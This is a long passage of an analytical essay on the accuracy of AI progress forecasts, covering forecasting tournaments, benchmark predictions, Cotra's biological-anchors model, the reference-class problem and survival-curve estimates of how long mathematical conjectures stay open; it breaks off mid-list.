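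Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules benefited because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no good evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

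### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, two years after the surprise of ChatGPT, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The 421 participants came mainly through X and the site's newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so as a group they already took rapid progress seriously. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with the survey's organisers.

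| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
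| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

On the benchmarks, the forecasters guessed too low slightly more often than too high, but they were much closer than the tournament participants had been. The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly by chance, because it combines answers from before and after OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best score from 2 to about 25 percent. The median of the earlier answers was around 30 percent too low, and the median of the later answers was around 10 percent too high.

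Some of those who underestimated Cybench ignored the trend in earlier scores. Others thought that companies would hesitate to publish evidence that their models were good at hacking. The overestimate on SWE-bench may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit that found tests rejecting correct solutions in about 16 percent of the problems, which would make a score of 88 percent very hard to reach legitimately.

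The revenue forecasts were the least accurate. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true combined rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, while revenue grew 4.8 times. Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. For revenue, 58 percent of those ranges contained the answer, compared with between 70 and 87 percent for the five benchmarks.

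Respondents had a mixed record in predicting OpenAI's risk ratings. They gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, which gave the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26. Many respondents had doubted that a chatbot could give a non-expert meaningful help with such weapons.

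More aggressive forecasts for 2025 turned out to be too early. The best known is AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes AI taking over all coding and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. The group's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The group later put the pace at 70 to 90 percent of what it had predicted.

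A pace of 65 percent means that events took about 1.5 times as long as predicted. At that pace, the scenario's 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 become 32 months, so the takeover of coding would begin around December 2027 and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. The later estimates of the pace imply that events took only 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as predicted.

The 65 percent depends on how the graders combined their figures. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. The individual results vary widely. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario expected the best SWE-bench score to rise from 72 to 85 percent, but in mid-2025 it was 74.5 percent. The length of coding task that AI could complete kept pace with a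 typical run of the group's model but fell well behind the curve in its published graph, which contained an error. Forecasters who grade themselves make many such choices, although this group's verdict on its own forecast was unflattering.

The most recent results again show AI progressing faster than forecast. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted ten achievements for 2026. She gave five of them about an 80 percent chance and five harder ones about 20 percent. In August, she judged in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. Several AI systems had solved every problem at that summer's mathematics olympiad, and one had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. No AI had organised a wedding, and she couldn't tell whether one could manage a child's birthday party. Counting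 in August favours fast progress, because successes can be counted as soon as they happen but failures can't be confirmed until the end of the year. However, this bias can't easily explain how far AI exceeded her forecast in mathematics.

### The wrong growth rate in Cotra's 2020 forecast

Cotra is better known for a much longer-range forecast. In 2020 she estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train it with the computing power that would be available. She based the amount needed on several biological comparisons, or "anchors", including the computation in a human brain and in all the brains in evolutionary history. She then projected how much companies would spend, how fast computing would become cheaper and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. She estimated that enough computing power would most likely become available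 in the 2050s.

Forecasts for human-level AI have moved much earlier since 2020, when critics of Cotra's forecast mostly attacked its anchors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the anchors mattered little. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one would barely have changed the forecast date. Cotra was also fairly close on spending and hardware prices, even though few people in 2020 expected companies to build data centres on today's scale.

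Her main error was in algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the true rate was about 200 percent. An efficiency gain of 30 percent multiplies the value of a computer by 1.3, and a gain of 200 percent multiplies it by 3. Combined with the growth in hardware, this gives the growth in effective computing power:

- Forecast: about 2.8 × 1.3 = 3.6 times a year
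- Actual: about 3.6 × 3.0 = 10.7 times a year, allowing for rounding

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from hardware, partly because companies ran each training session for longer, which the forecast had ignored. If effective computing power has to grow by a factor of a trillion, this takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and about 12 years at 10.7 times, so the choice of growth rate moves the forecast date by about a decade.

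The 30 percent came mainly from a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation successive programs needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The requirement halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 percent a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, because researchers can directly optimise for a simple benchmark but not for a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. Her argument was sensible, but she should have raised the rate instead. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on tasks like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the easy gains.

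Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. She also entered it as a single value rather than a range, which made the final forecast look more certain than it was. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now consider most likely.

Other forecasters made the same mistake two years later. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the 2022 tournament's answers with Epoch AI's estimates. For yearly algorithmic improvement, the superforecasters' range works out to 23 to 58 percent and the experts' to 41 to 70 percent, while Epoch AI's was 62 to about 350 percent. For yearly growth in spending, the superforecasters said 6 to 11 percent and Epoch AI 34 to 91 percent. Cotra's spending forecast had been much closer than the superforecasters'.

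When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the estimated date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra's inputs have proved wrong, but her date can't be scored yet because transformative AI hasn't arrived. The 2030 date is another forecast from the same kind of model, and it will be too early if the remaining work needs something that more computing power can't supply.

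### Predictions that came too early

Public claims with short deadlines have mostly overestimated AI progress, whereas the tournament forecasts underestimated it. In her yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor found that most of the predictions she had collected about 2025 overestimated what AI would be able to do. Like the older collections of public statements, her list probably contains too many bold predictions.

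In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. Taylor marked this as false in September, at least in any sense that matters, since the number of lines written is a poor measure of who is doing the work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Even at an AI company, then, the share was apparently still below 90 percent after 14 months. The actual wait is therefore at least 2.3 times the predicted wait if he meant six months, or almost 5 times if he meant three.

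Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a forecast Taylor judged mostly false. In 2025 he expected AI smarter than any human at anything by the end of 2026 "for sure". In November he announced that superintelligence had arrived, which fits his forecast, but Yann LeCun's examples of driving and household work are evidence against it. A popular account on X predicted that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months, which did not happen. Amodei and Musk sell AI, so they also have commercial reasons to sound confident.

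Some failed predictions were more reasonable than they look. The AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but a year later a mathematician working with a different company's model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who had dismissed the idea in 2024 would have been wrong to treat the missed deadline as confirmation.

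Open Philanthropy examined a tournament on AI progress held on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and found that participants had expected too little on benchmarks but too much on measures of computing power, publications and economic activity. These errors cancelled out, leaving no overall bias. The results partly fit a pattern in which forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how much people will use it. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, since AI companies earned almost twice what the AI Digest's enthusiasts had expected. A company can pay for AI long before it reorganises its work or dismisses anyone, so revenue may grow earlier than other economic effects.

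### Whether benchmark errors carry over to transformative AI

The best reason to think the benchmark errors matter for longer forecasts is that the two kinds of forecast share some assumptions. The tournament's participants expected slow growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency. A forecast of transformative AI based on those growth rates would probably have given too late a date, for the same reason that the participants underestimated progress on MATH. Correcting the rates should bring the date forward, and Cotra's model shows how large the effect can be.

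Good benchmark forecasters may not be good judges of when transformative AI will come. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views about existential risk. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it by 2030, but a difference that small could easily arise by chance. So we can't use the 2025 results to decide which group to believe.

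Forecasters who expect similar progress on benchmarks can still disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that transformative AI is several decades away, though he doesn't expect benchmark progress to stall. He differs from Eli Lifland, one of the creators of AI 2027, largely over how strongly high scores indicate an ability to do real work. A RE-Bench task has a clear goal and quick feedback, which are missing from a research project with millions of lines of code and many people working at once.

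Cotra gives a similar reason for not automatically bringing her longer-term forecasts forward after her 2026 predictions came true early. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier than average for AI. Most jobs are more like planning a wedding, with a hundred guests, several suppliers and no answer key, than like solving the six precisely worded problems of a mathematics olympiad.

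Accuracy may also depend on how far ahead a forecast looks. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) found no strong evidence that the Metaculus forecasts were worse at about two years than at less than one. This is mildly reassuring about short-range forecasts, but it is almost no evidence about forecasts for 20 or 30 years ahead, where a small error in the growth rate compounds for much longer.

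The direction of the errors has also varied. Experts in 2016 were about right on average, forecasters in 2022 predicted far too little progress, the AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks, and AI 2027 predicted too much progress. These were different groups, so the changes don't all reflect learning. But a correction based only on the 2022 tournament would have made the good benchmark forecasts for 2025 less accurate.

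The benchmark record is most useful for forecasting what AI can do under test conditions. Suppose someone expects AI to take six years to master well-defined office tasks, six more to become reliable in messy work and eight more to transform the economy, or 20 years in total. If she thinks the recent surprises justify cutting the first period by a third, her total falls to 18 years. Cutting the whole forecast by a third would bring it down to about 13, but this assumes that better benchmark results mean companies will reorganise faster. She would need separate evidence for that, such as signs that AI systems are already speeding up their own adoption.

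## Choosing a reference class

Anyone who corrects a forecast using the errors of earlier ones has to decide which earlier forecasts are comparable. The wait I. J. Good forecast in 1962 was too short by a factor of at least four. In 2022, experts forecast when AI would win olympiad gold, and it took only about 0.4 times as long as they expected. If someone now expects AGI in ten years, correcting by Good's error gives at least 40 years, and correcting by the experts' error gives about four. Both errors come from knowledgeable people predicting AI, so it isn't obvious which one to use.

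In computer chess, the apparently sensible correction of moving forecasts later would have made most of them less accurate. In 1989 David Levy, a chess master who wrote about computer chess, asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. MIRI gives the answers in a 2013 review. One participant named the right year, 1997. Thirteen named years from 1992 to 1995, 28 named years from 1998 to 2056, and one said never.

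Suppose the participant who was right had corrected for past optimism. Herbert Simon had predicted a ten-year wait in 1957, and 32 years had passed, so the ratio of the actual wait to his predicted wait was already at least 3.2. Multiplying the participant's eight years by 3.2 gives about 26 years, or 2015, which is 18 years too late. Extending the steady improvement of chess programs over the previous two decades gave almost exactly the right answer. But in 1957 there were hardly any chess programs from which to extend a trend.

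### One event, many classes

The logician John Venn described the general problem in *The Logic of Chance* in the 19th century. Every event has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes. In his invented example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. The first statistic implies that Madeira will probably harm him and the second that it will probably help him, yet both statistics can be correct.

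In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach recommended using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". For Smith, this would be Englishmen with consumption who live in Madeira, if someone has counted enough of them. If nobody has, the rule doesn't determine which of the two wider classes to use, because neither contains the other. Reichenbach also didn't specify how many cases make statistics reliable, and a forecaster who keeps narrowing the class eventually has only the case in question left.

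The narrowest reference class for human-level AI has no completed cases. A forecaster could widen it to technologies that run on computers, research problems that have stayed open for 70 years, or inventions that replaced human labour. These classes overlap, but none contains the others, so she can't use Reichenbach's rule to choose between them.

Philosophers usually treated this as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that versions of the other main accounts have the same difficulty, including subjectivism, which treats probability as a person's degree of belief. A strict subjectivist can let Smith's doctor put the chance of benefit at 10 percent or at 90 percent, as long as her beliefs are consistent with one another. This avoids the problem but gives her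 no reason to act on one number rather than the other. Once she asks which number the evidence supports, she has to choose a class again.

Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. Smith has a 10 percent chance of benefiting given that he is English and a 90 percent chance given that he has consumption, and these statements don't conflict. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which condition the doctor should use. A later paper, *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), similarly argues that the real task is to work out which objective considerations should constrain a person's beliefs.

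People still use reference classes successfully when they have enough cases to test which grouping works. A car insurer can divide last year's customers by age, postcode or type of car and see which division best predicts this year's claims. Nobody can run this test for the first arrival of human-level AI, because it is a single event.

### Why comparison works for building projects

Reference class forecasting, or predicting from how similar past cases turned out, works well for plans that people make repeatedly. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know that similar ones ran late.

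Kahneman had made this mistake himself on a team designing a school curriculum in Israel, the kind of project that the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* uses to illustrate the method. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked its curriculum expert how comparable groups had done. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this when he gave his own optimistic estimate. The team finished after eight years.

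Students make the same mistake. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes Japanese students who expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They told researchers that they had finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past. Thinking about the details can make predictions less accurate. People who planned where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were only asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before Christmas.

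Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. The planner collects past projects of the same type, works out how much each exceeded its budget, and adds enough to the new budget to cover a chosen share of those overruns. The planner doesn't need to know what will go wrong. Guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for the British government in 2004 implied that half of rail projects would overrun by more than 40 percent and a fifth by more than 57 percent. Planners of a tram line in Edinburgh had a base estimate of £255 million, so by these figures they needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and about £400 million for an 80 percent chance.

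Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the institute that became MIRI, compares forecasting from a reference class to drawing another ball from a barrel after drawing many similar ones. He says it works because there are many past cases, the new case differs from them no more than they differ from one another, and the causes are much the same each time. Rail projects come close to meeting these conditions, since most have a budget, a route and a completion date, and their planners often have similar reasons to underestimate the cost.

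No one has built human-level AI, and forecasters don't agree on what would count as building it. A reference class of other technologies includes cases that took a long time for very different reasons. Benchmark forecasts come closer to Yudkowsky's barrel of similar cases, because forecasters have predicted results on many similar tests and soon learned the outcomes. Even so, the direction of their errors changed between 2022 and 2025.

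### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people reject comparisons too readily. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) replied to Yudkowsky's claim that no past situation is similar enough to give an outside view of when AI will arrive. Hanson suggested collecting cases in which someone predicted an event and called it unlike anything before it, then counting how many of the events happened and how long they took. He didn't expect this to be precise, but he argued that forecasts from the details of a case are so often bad that a crude comparison usually improves on them, just as simple statistical formulas often beat sophisticated human judgement.

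Earlier in the same exchange (*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*), Yudkowsky (2005) objected that Hanson had invented this class after forming an opinion about AI. He asked why Hanson shouldn't use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No one had published a list of events called unprecedented, so the researcher would have to search for them. A sceptic would tend to remember failed prophecies, while an enthusiast would remember aeroplanes and nuclear reactors. For Yudkowsky, a forecaster takes the outside view only when there is an obvious class, such as earlier attempts to write a curriculum, and a statistical paper or an expert can supply the results.

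Hanson's better-known comparison uses the history of economic growth. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers doubled every 860 years. After about 1730, the industrial economy doubled every 58 years at first and later about every 15 years. He inferred that another such transition could produce an economy that doubles every one to two weeks.

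Hanson's figures also allow a rough estimate of when the next transition might come. Dividing the length of each earlier period by its doubling time gives about 16 doublings for animal brains, 9 for hunters and 7 for farmers. The industrial economy has existed for almost 300 years, which is 5 doublings at the slow early rate and 20 at the current one. If it has had 20, more than any earlier period, the next transition might be overdue. If it has had only 5 and needs 16, the transition is about 165 years away at the current rate. Such a wide range is reasonable with only three completed cases, but it gives little help in choosing between 2030 and 2060.

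Others put AI in different classes. A blogger called taw compared belief in a coming AI transformation with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which in his view had never come true. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as well compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which would make anyone who expected things to continue as before look absurdly cautious. He called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled their examples.

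Yudkowsky's most serious objection was to treating a comparison as the end of the discussion. Hanson had warned in 2008 that people would make excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, partly to show off inside knowledge. Yudkowsky thought this made offering further evidence look like a character flaw. The student experiments showed that people planning an essay should simply use their past record, but not that someone with a few growth rates should ignore what is known about AI.

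Hanson replied in the comments that the description was unfair because he had kept debating the details for years. He also said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. "Population" and "economic output" have long records of use, and he wanted a similar record for "self-improving intelligence" before relying on it. He applies the same standard to preparing for AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that people should usually wait until a problem takes substantial form before working on it, and that the case for starting early depends mostly on arguments that AI is an exception.

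Hanson is right that a forecaster who declines to compare relies on intuition, which has a poor record, so declining isn't neutral. But his evidence that crude comparisons help comes mostly from tasks where researchers could check many answers. It doesn't show that growth rates from three prehistoric and historical transitions are a better guide to AI than a study of AI. A weak reference class should therefore have little influence on the forecast, whether or not anyone calls it an outside view.

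### Dropping the phrase "outside view"

*Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) recommends that people stop using the phrase "outside view" because it had come to cover many different methods, including extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to a survey and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was at first enthusiastic about outside views, guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he came across involved a reference class. He lists Ajeya Cotra's forecast from computing power among both the things people call outside views and the things they call inside views.

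The confusion matters because evidence that one method works isn't evidence that the others do. Suppose someone expects AGI in ten years, remembers that projects usually run late, and doubles the figure to 20. If she calls this the outside view, she implies that it is supported by studies in which people looked up what had happened before. But she didn't look anything up, and she chose the factor of two by intuition. She also hasn't asked whether other biases skew her estimate in the opposite direction, as they did for the superforecasters in 2022. Her correction may still be reasonable, but Kokotajlo would have her call it a bias correction and say where the factor came from.

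He says he loves reference classes and doesn't want people to give them up. But he reserves the term for sets with a decent number of closely similar cases, and suggests "analogy" for looser comparisons. By this standard, Hanson's growth periods are an analogy.

A later reviewer of the essay agreed with much of the advice but thought a permanent ban went too far, since people also misuse words like "truth" and nobody wants to abolish them. Another reader kept using "inside view" and "outside view" because they mark a real difference between looking at mechanisms and looking at patterns. Kokotajlo stood by the ban. Forecasters can accept his practical point without settling this, because "outside view" does no harm if they also name and count the cases in the same sentence.

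### A test case from biology

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) criticizes a long series of forecasts that compare computers with brains. He starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 studied the retina and estimated that the whole human brain performs about ten trillion operations per second. Moravec expected both supercomputers of that speed and human-level AI by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive around then.

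The essay is an imaginary dialogue in which a character called Humbali defends Moravec's date as a base rate. He thinks a humble forecaster who is unsure about everything else should centre her forecast on 2010. Yudkowsky replies that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of available computing power but almost no information about the other two. The brain shows how much computation evolution used, but engineers work so differently that they might need far more or far less.

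Yudkowsky also compares computation with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that Moravec's comparison seems more plausible only because we know less about how brains use computation than about how they use energy.

He is right that Moravec didn't have a base rate. A base rate needs a group of past cases with known outcomes, and Moravec had a single example, the brain, and no thinking machines. Humbali makes the mistake Kokotajlo describes, treating a rough estimate as a well-tested method. The energy comparison is less convincing. Comparing resources is useful if a shortage of that resource limits progress, and AI has never been limited by access to 20 watts of power. By 2020 there was evidence that more computing power made AI systems more capable. Moravec didn't have that evidence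 in 1988, so his forecast was weaker than later ones of the same kind.

The essay's main target was Cotra's 2020 report. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's earlier review, the report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. The report's defenders replied that it used biology to set a rough upper limit on the computing power needed, rather than to pinpoint a date. An upper limit is easier to defend, because the computing power used by evolution could be more than enough even if engineers don't need that much. But an upper limit can show only that AI will probably arrive by a certain date. It can't show that an earlier arrival is unlikely, so the report's 10 percent for 2031 needed other support.

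In 2026 Alexander revisited the dispute on Astral Codex Ten. He thought that Cotra's assumption of smooth, measurable progress had mostly held up, despite her error about algorithms. Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to AI that would make such calculations irrelevant, and Alexander thought none had appeared. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before the 2050s. Current methods might succeed sooner than Cotra thought, and if they didn't, researchers would find better ones in the meantime. Alexander thought this reasoning was basically right.

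*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that this is too favorable to Cotra's method. Multiplying rough guesses can work well because their errors partly cancel. If five guesses are each off by about a factor of two, their product is typically off by a factor of less than five. This fails if one guess has no connection with reality. Cotra's highest estimate counted the computation in all animal brains during evolution, and more than 90 percent of that computation came from nematodes, which are tiny worms. The essay doubts that the worms' computation had any bearing on how humans evolved.

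Alexander pointed out that the highest and lowest estimates cancelled out. In the reply's example, an economist forecasts 2.5 percent growth but gives some weight to the Second Coming, which would end all work, and some to aliens arriving with advanced technology. These might cancel out too, but a prime minister would have good reason to doubt the rest of the forecast. The comparison is unfair to Cotra, as the essay says, because her central estimate had its own clear justification. But the essay is right that an accurate average isn't evidence that each part of it was sensible.

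The essay also disputes the claim that nothing fundamental had changed. Each of OpenAI's earlier models used about 100 times as much computing power in training as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of the improvement came from letting models do more computation while answering a question. One commenter replied that this gain is limited, because a model that computes for long enough costs more than a person.

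The essay concludes that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right, which is premature because transformative AI hasn't arrived. Yudkowsky also gave few dates that anyone could score. He made an even-odds bet on 2030, but not entirely seriously. In 1999, as a teenager, he predicted self-improving AI in 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He includes this failure in his essay but denies that it shows nobody else can do better. The dispute gives good reason to reject biological figures as a base rate, but much weaker reason to reject every forecast that uses computing power.

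### Whether AI has any suitable class

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more general objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argued that governments shouldn't rely on numerical estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Past cases are an excellent guide to coin tosses and a good enough guide to car accidents. They are less reliable for political events such as a country leaving the euro, though a forecaster can still compare these with other failed negotiations or treaty withdrawals. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much less like any past event.

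Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reference classes people had proposed, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. They argued that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. AI belongs to many classes, but their objection is that none is similar enough to justify a numerical estimate. This is close to the complaint that AI has too many possible classes.

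Their argument is weaker for questions of timing. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody could score a forecast of it afterwards. But technical problems have often been solved after long waits, and people can check every year whether AI has reached a milestone. The question of timing is also more modest than the one about extinction. Past waiting times can help estimate how long hard problems tend to remain unsolved despite effort, but they don't show what a solution would do to society.

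Part of the objection still applies. Narayanan and Kapoor stress, among other uncertainties, that superintelligent AI may not be possible to build, and we can't settle that from the waiting times for bridges or mathematical proofs. The more capable AI must be to count as transformative, the less it resembles ordinary inventions. A class of past technologies is therefore better evidence about AI that can do most office work than about AI far beyond human ability.

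They also set a high standard because governments can force people to bear the burdens of a policy, and so owe them a justification that doesn't rest on a forecaster's intuition. A student choosing a career doesn't owe anyone that justification, but she still has to assume something about when AI will arrive, even if she never puts a number on it. Using a weak comparison may be better than relying on an assumption she hasn't noticed.

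### Checking a class before using it

The easiest fault to find in a reference class is missing failures. Someone who expects a well-funded AI project to succeed quickly might cite the Manhattan Project, which took about three years, and the Apollo programme, which took eight. Both are famous because they worked. Two projects that failed are Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and ZETA, a British fusion machine whose team announced success in 1958 and withdrew the claim within months. Adding them lowers the success rate from 100 to 50 percent. Including failures also makes the forecast date later. Among Kahneman's curriculum teams, those that finished took seven to ten years, but 40 percent never finished, so a new team would reach an even chance of success only towards the end of that period.

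A forecaster should also ask who selected the cases and what they already believed. The best protection against biased selection is to write down the rule for inclusion before looking at the waiting times, then ask someone with no stake in the answer to apply it. If their list is very different from the forecaster's, the rule leaves too much to judgement. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy at least names its classes, which include ambitious technologies and notable mathematical conjectures, according to Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines*. Readers can dispute a named class much more easily than a vague impression that such things take a long time.

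Cases that look alike may have taken a long time for different reasons. In a lecture in the early 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert discussed three unsolved problems. He thought everyone present would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and none would see a proof that a particular number built from the square root of 2 is transcendental, meaning it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. According to MIRI, he had the order backwards. The transcendence proof took only a few years, the proof of Fermat's last theorem came in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open in 2013. If Hilbert couldn't tell which of these problems were similar in difficulty, an outsider should be careful about treating "famous conjectures" as a single class.

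To choose a reference class for AI, a forecaster has to say what she thinks is causing the delay. If the main obstacle is computing power, the best comparisons are technologies that became possible when a steadily falling cost fell far enough. If AI still needs an undiscovered idea, fusion and mathematical conjectures are more relevant. If capable AI exists and companies are slow to reorganise around it, the electrification of factories is a better comparison. The right class may therefore differ between AGI and transformative AI, even for a forecaster who thinks one will lead to the other.

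Finally, she should try a rival class and see whether her decision changes. Suppose she expects AGI in ten years. Good's ratio would lengthen that to at least 40 years, and the olympiad experts' ratio would shorten it to about four. A government deciding whether to spend two years drafting safety rules can reasonably start now under either forecast, because little is lost by drafting early. A student deciding whether to begin ten years of medical training has a harder choice, because AGI would arrive before she qualified under one forecast and after she had practised for at least 30 years under the other. Averaging the two gives 22 years, which neither class supports. The student would do better to find out which class fits AI more closely, or to look for training that would be worth having whether AGI arrives in four years or 40.

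## Estimating how long hard problems take

After choosing a class of hard problems, a forecaster has to estimate how long they take to solve, even though some will still be unsolved, or "censored". Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that uses both finished and unfinished cases.

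### A survival curve by hand

In a hypothetical set of five math problems, mathematicians solved A after 10 years, C after 40 and D after 60, while B is still open after 20 years and E after 90. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates what share of such problems remains unsolved at each age.

All five problems lasted at least 10 years, and one was solved at that point, leaving 80 percent unsolved. B drops out of the calculation at 20 years because nobody knows what will happen to it after that. Only C, D and E are still being observed at 40 years, when C is solved and two-thirds of them remain. Multiplying 80 percent by two-thirds gives an estimate that 53 percent of problems are still unsolved after 40 years. D is solved next, leaving one of the last two unsolved, which halves the estimate to 27 percent.

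| Age in years | Event | Problems observed up to this age | Share of them left | Estimated share of all problems unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A solved | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 20 | B still open today | 4 | no change | 80% |
| 40 | C solved | 3 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 60 | D solved | 2 | 1/2 | 27% |
| 90 | E still open today | 1 | no change | 27% |

The estimate first drops below one half at 60 years, so the median wait is 60 years. Using only the three solved problems, or counting B and E as solved today, would give a median of 40 years.

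The late part of such a curve often depends on very few cases. Here, D alone halved the estimate. The method also assumes that problems still open today are as likely to be solved as older problems were at the same age. If B belongs to a newer and harder type of problem, the true curve falls more slowly than this one.

### Mathematical conjectures

Mathematics has some of the best data for a curve like this, because conjectures usually have a known starting date and a clear end. In 2014 AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was settled, then updated the list in 2020. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, drew the Kaplan–Meier curve and found that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted it closely. On that exponential curve, the yearly chance of success is constant, so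 an open conjecture has an even chance of being settled in the next 117 years whether it is ten years old or 200.

The fit leaves out the last data point, at 750 years, where the share of unsolved conjectures reaches zero. An exponential curve never reaches zero, and the spreadsheet function couldn't handle a zero. The omission hardly matters, because the fitted curve has only about 1 percent of conjectures unsolved at that age.

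The choice of conjectures is a bigger problem. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the estimated wait too short. They may also pay more attention to conjectures that resist solution, which would make it too long. A conjecture that someone proves within a month rarely gets a name or a mention in an encyclopedia. Bergal admits both biases and adds that recently solved conjectures are probably easier to remember, and that the final hundred years contain few data points. Nobody has measured these effects, so we have no good reason to assume they cancel out.

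AI Impacts' summary rounds the half-life to "about 100 years", and this rounding explains why people quote two different yearly rates from the same project. The yearly chance is 1 − 0.5^(1/half-life):

- Half-life of 100 years: 0.69 percent, or about 1 in 145
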